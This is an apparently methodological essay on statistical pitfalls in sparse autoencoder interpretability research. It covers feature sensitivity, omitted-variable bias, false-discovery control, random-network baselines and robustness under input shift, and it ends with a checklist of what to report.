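The examples researchers use to label a dictionary feature show what activates it, but not how often it fails to activate on similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short texts that activate a feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that also activated it.

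In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity here is the share of texts written by GPT-4.1-mini to imitate a feature's real examples that activate the feature. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the low scores. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

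Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one is active, as when a "math" feature misses texts about algebra. The averages include only fairly common features that still activate on short extracts. These criteria excluded 79 percent of the features in the largest dictionaries, so averages over whole dictionaries could be quite different.

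These misses matter when the feature stands in for a concept, but not when a claim is only about the feature's own strength, which researchers record exactly. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, truth raises the output by 1, and a truth feature fires on a random share s of the true statements and on no false ones. The statements where it doesn't fire then include some true ones, so the slope on the feature is 1/(2 − s) instead of 1.

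Misses in a control cause larger errors. In the earlier example, truth adds 1 to the output and familiarity adds 2. The slope on truth is 2.2 without controls and 1 with familiarity as a control. The last column below shows the effect of using a control feature that fires on only some of the familiar statements.

| Share of instances the feature catches | Slope on an imperfect truth feature | Slope on truth, controlling for an imperfect familiarity feature |
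|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 93% | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 86% | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.91 |

At 86 percent, which is typical of the largest dictionaries, a third of the bias from familiarity remains. A bound can cover the rest in principle, because the familiarity that the feature misses is an omitted influence. But the imperfect feature is also a poor benchmark, because at 50 percent it explains 12 percent of the variance in truth, whereas real familiarity explains 36 percent.

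The simplest remedy is to use the true labels when researchers know them because they wrote or chose the inputs. Otherwise, researchers can measure how often the feature misses and correct the slope, provided the misses are random. Absorption makes the misses systematic, so researchers should first add the specific features back to the general one. Economists often deal with random noise by using a second measurement as an instrument for the first, which requires the two measurements to have unrelated errors. The errors of two dictionaries for the same network may be related, since Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

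### The best of thousands of features

Researchers often search a whole dictionary for the feature most strongly associated with a behaviour and report that feature. Part of its lead over the other features is due to chance. If 24,576 independent, roughly normal features had nothing to do with an output, the largest correlation between any of them and the output over 300 prompts would typically still be about 0.24.

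False-discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the features that researchers select. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a version based on knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. It then fits one model to all the features and copies, and scores each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so strongly negative scores reveal roughly how many strongly positive ones are due to chance:

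estimated false share = (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t)

The method selects every feature that scores at least t, using the lowest t that keeps this share under the target. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active features of a dictionary for Pythia-70M, with the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews as the outcome. At a target of 10 percent, it selected 129 features.

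The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar treats them as normal, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious, but a test can easily miss a real association. The outcome was the sentences' sentiment rather than Pythia's output, so the result shows what information the activations contain but not how Pythia uses it.

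Correcting for luck does not remove omitted-variable bias either. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that differ between GPT-2 Small's successes and failures at predicting which of two people receives an object. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed a strict correction. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the other 255.

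The evidence does not support blaming this feature, or a confusion with cryptography, for the failures. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the feature, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts went from three to two. When they generated new prompts from four other random seeds, GPT-2 still failed on at least 75 percent of the prompts about keys, so the behaviour is real, but a different feature came first each time.

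*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop poster by Khera, combines false-discovery control with ablation. The test works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a researcher starts with a stake of 1 and, before each prompt, bets 40 percent of the current stake that deleting the feature will lower the model's score for the right answer. The stake is multiplied by 1.4 if the researcher wins the bet and by 0.6 if not. If the feature has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

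That limit applies to the whole series of bets, so the researcher can check the results after every prompt and stop at any time. Doing this would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. To test K features at a false-discovery rate of α, the researcher selects the largest group of k features whose stakes are all at least K/(αk). With 89 features and a rate of 5 percent, each feature in a group of six would need a stake of about 297. If deleting a feature lowered the score on 70 percent of prompts, its stake would typically reach that level in about 70 prompts.

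Khera used ablation to select six of 89 candidate features for the same task in GPT-2 Small, and five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs selected none. The two results are not quite comparable, because knockoffs test for an association and ablation tests for an effect. Ablation is closer to the test that most claims about features need, though it can have side effects or trigger a backup mechanism in the model.

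*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses similar bets to estimate the size of an effect. For a circuit of three attention heads in GPT-2 Small, 110 prompts were enough to establish that restoring the heads' original activations recovers at least 90 percent of the behaviour on average. A simpler method that also allows repeated checking could not establish this with 2,000 prompts.

More data will eliminate luck, but ranking features by slope also favours those with the most bias. Suppose a dictionary has 25,000 features, whose true effects and biases are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. The largest slope will be about 1.8, but only a fifth of the variance in slopes comes from true effects, so that feature's expected effect is 0.36. New inputs of the same kind would reproduce the slope of 1.8. A benchmark based on typical features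 would also be too lenient, because the top-ranked feature's bias is much larger than is typical.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this. When they chose features for their large slopes and steered slightly along them, the output typically moved by only 0.25 to 0.76 percent of what the slope implied. The shortfall was smaller for features selected by an importance test. In every model and task they compared, deleting features chosen by their gradient-based effects changed the output on new prompts more than deleting features chosen by slope or correlation.

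### Results that a random network also gives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem.

One experiment gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, were significantly correlated with the sentences' sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. Some of the correlations may be luck, since one unrelated component in twenty would pass the significance threshold. The probe probably succeeded because random weights scramble the words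 of a sentence without erasing them, so it could still learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Sentiment can be read from the random network, but it would be wrong to infer that the network has learned anything about it.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many networks with the same design and random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

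The test used 20 random versions of BERT and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing. Their advantage over probes on the random versions grew in later layers but was never significant. For parts of speech, the advantage was significant only in the middle layers. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all of them. Correcting for tests on 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

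The choice of weights to randomise also matters. Méloux and colleagues studied whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are, using comparison networks that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights after them. The trained model's final layers did better than these networks, which is evidence that the later layers add something to what the embeddings contain.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar, and it would not detect omitted-variable bias. The truth feature's slope of 1.04 could exceed the slope in every random network even though more than half of the 1.04 is bias.

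They trace the wider problem to non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same data equally well. In their framework, researchers specify which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, two circuits that each contain one pathway will both reproduce the output. Testing more prompts will not settle which circuit is right, and researchers also have to consider explanations in which either pathway is enough.

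The truth-feature regressions have the same problem. Adding u gives the same predictions as adding only the part of u that the other regressors don't predict, but the slopes differ. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits. An omitted-variable bound does this for explanations that differ only in what the regression leaves out.

Their criticism applies mainly to claims about mechanisms, because they accept that the effect of a fully specified edit has a single correct value. "This edit raises the logit by 0.5 on these prompts" is therefore a much safer claim than "this feature is how the model recognises truth".

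### When the inputs change

Even the safer claim covers only "these prompts", because every partial R² and every benchmark is calculated on one set of inputs. Suppose researchers rebalance their statements so that the correlation between truth and familiarity falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while the correlation between truth and the unnamed influence u stays at 0.3. The slope on the truth feature, controlling for familiarity, is now 0.95. With familiarity as the benchmark and k_D = 1, the range on the original statements was 0.29 to 1.79, which included the true slope of 0.50. On the rebalanced statements, the range is 0.81 to 1.10, which excludes the true slope because rebalancing weakened the benchmark but not the influence it was supposed to represent.

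Lin and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their work on distribution shift, where a model has labelled texts from one source and must perform well on another. The standard correction gives more weight to the labelled texts that resemble the new ones. It can use only what a numerical representation of the text captures, so it misses both lost details and facts outside the text. Lin and colleagues adapt the general bound to add a margin for these:

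worst-case loss = corrected loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The symbols mean the same as before, except that the outcome is now the model's loss on each text and the weights come from the standard correction. The bound assumes that, given full information, the expected loss on a text is the same in both sources, and that the first source contains every kind of text found in the second.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. The standard correction overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially when the alterations changed the logic a solution needs rather than only surface details. They then increased ρ × C_Y × C_D until the bound matched the true performance, and used the resulting value to measure what each representation leaves out. For every representation, this value was larger when the logic had changed, and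 GPT-4.1's own representation seemed to leave out the least. But they needed the true performance to find these values, so the experiment does not show that researchers could have chosen them beforehand.

They also trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss. In a test with simulated labels and known omitted variables, these models increasingly outperformed the standard correction as the omitted variables became stronger. In tests with real labels, a moderate margin improved the results but a large one made them worse. The best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so a value from one task may be useless for another.

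Lin and colleagues do not consider claims about features, but a simple bound follows from similar reasoning. Let e be the effect of an edit on one input, and let w be how many times as common that input is in the new set as in the old one. The average effect can then change by at most

sd(e) × √(ν² − 1)

where ν² is the average of w² over the old inputs. If the effect averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ν² is 1.2, the new average must lie between 0.37 and 0.63. It could reach zero only if ν² were at least 3.8, which is the value for a new set drawn entirely from one particular quarter or so of the old inputs.

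This bound needs an effect for each input, which edits and gradients provide but a regression slope does not. It also needs overlap between the states that the old and new prompts produce, so there is no bound if a new jailbreak puts the network in a state that none of the old prompts produced. One of Lin and colleagues' assumptions is easier to satisfy here, because a network with fixed weights responds to the same state in the same way wherever the prompt came from. Researchers who already have the new prompts can repeat the edit on them without labels, so the bound is useful mainly for prompts that nobody has seen yet. For those prompts, researchers have to assume a value for ν.

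Changing the interventions can matter as much as changing the inputs. Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer of an image classifier and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping the remaining units' values between images. The two networks agreed in 99 percent of tests when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but in only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

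### What to report

Asiaee recommends that researchers name the inputs, interventions and score behind any result, and that those who search many components either correct for it or warn that their intervals are too optimistic. For a feature's effect, a reader would also need to know about the remainder and the quality of the feature. A report should state:

- the outcome, the set of inputs, and the exact quantity, including the size and position of any edit;
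- how many features the researchers searched, how they chose this one, and whether they estimated its effect on new inputs;
- how often the feature and the controls miss their concepts or respond to something else;
- the slope and R² with and without controls, how much of the feature's variance the controls leave unexplained, and the extreme threshold with the benchmark used to judge it;
- the effect of an edit and its measured side effects, or the reason for not making one;
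- whether random networks give a similar result, and whether a second dictionary contains the same feature;
- how much the effect varies between inputs, and what happened on at least one different set.
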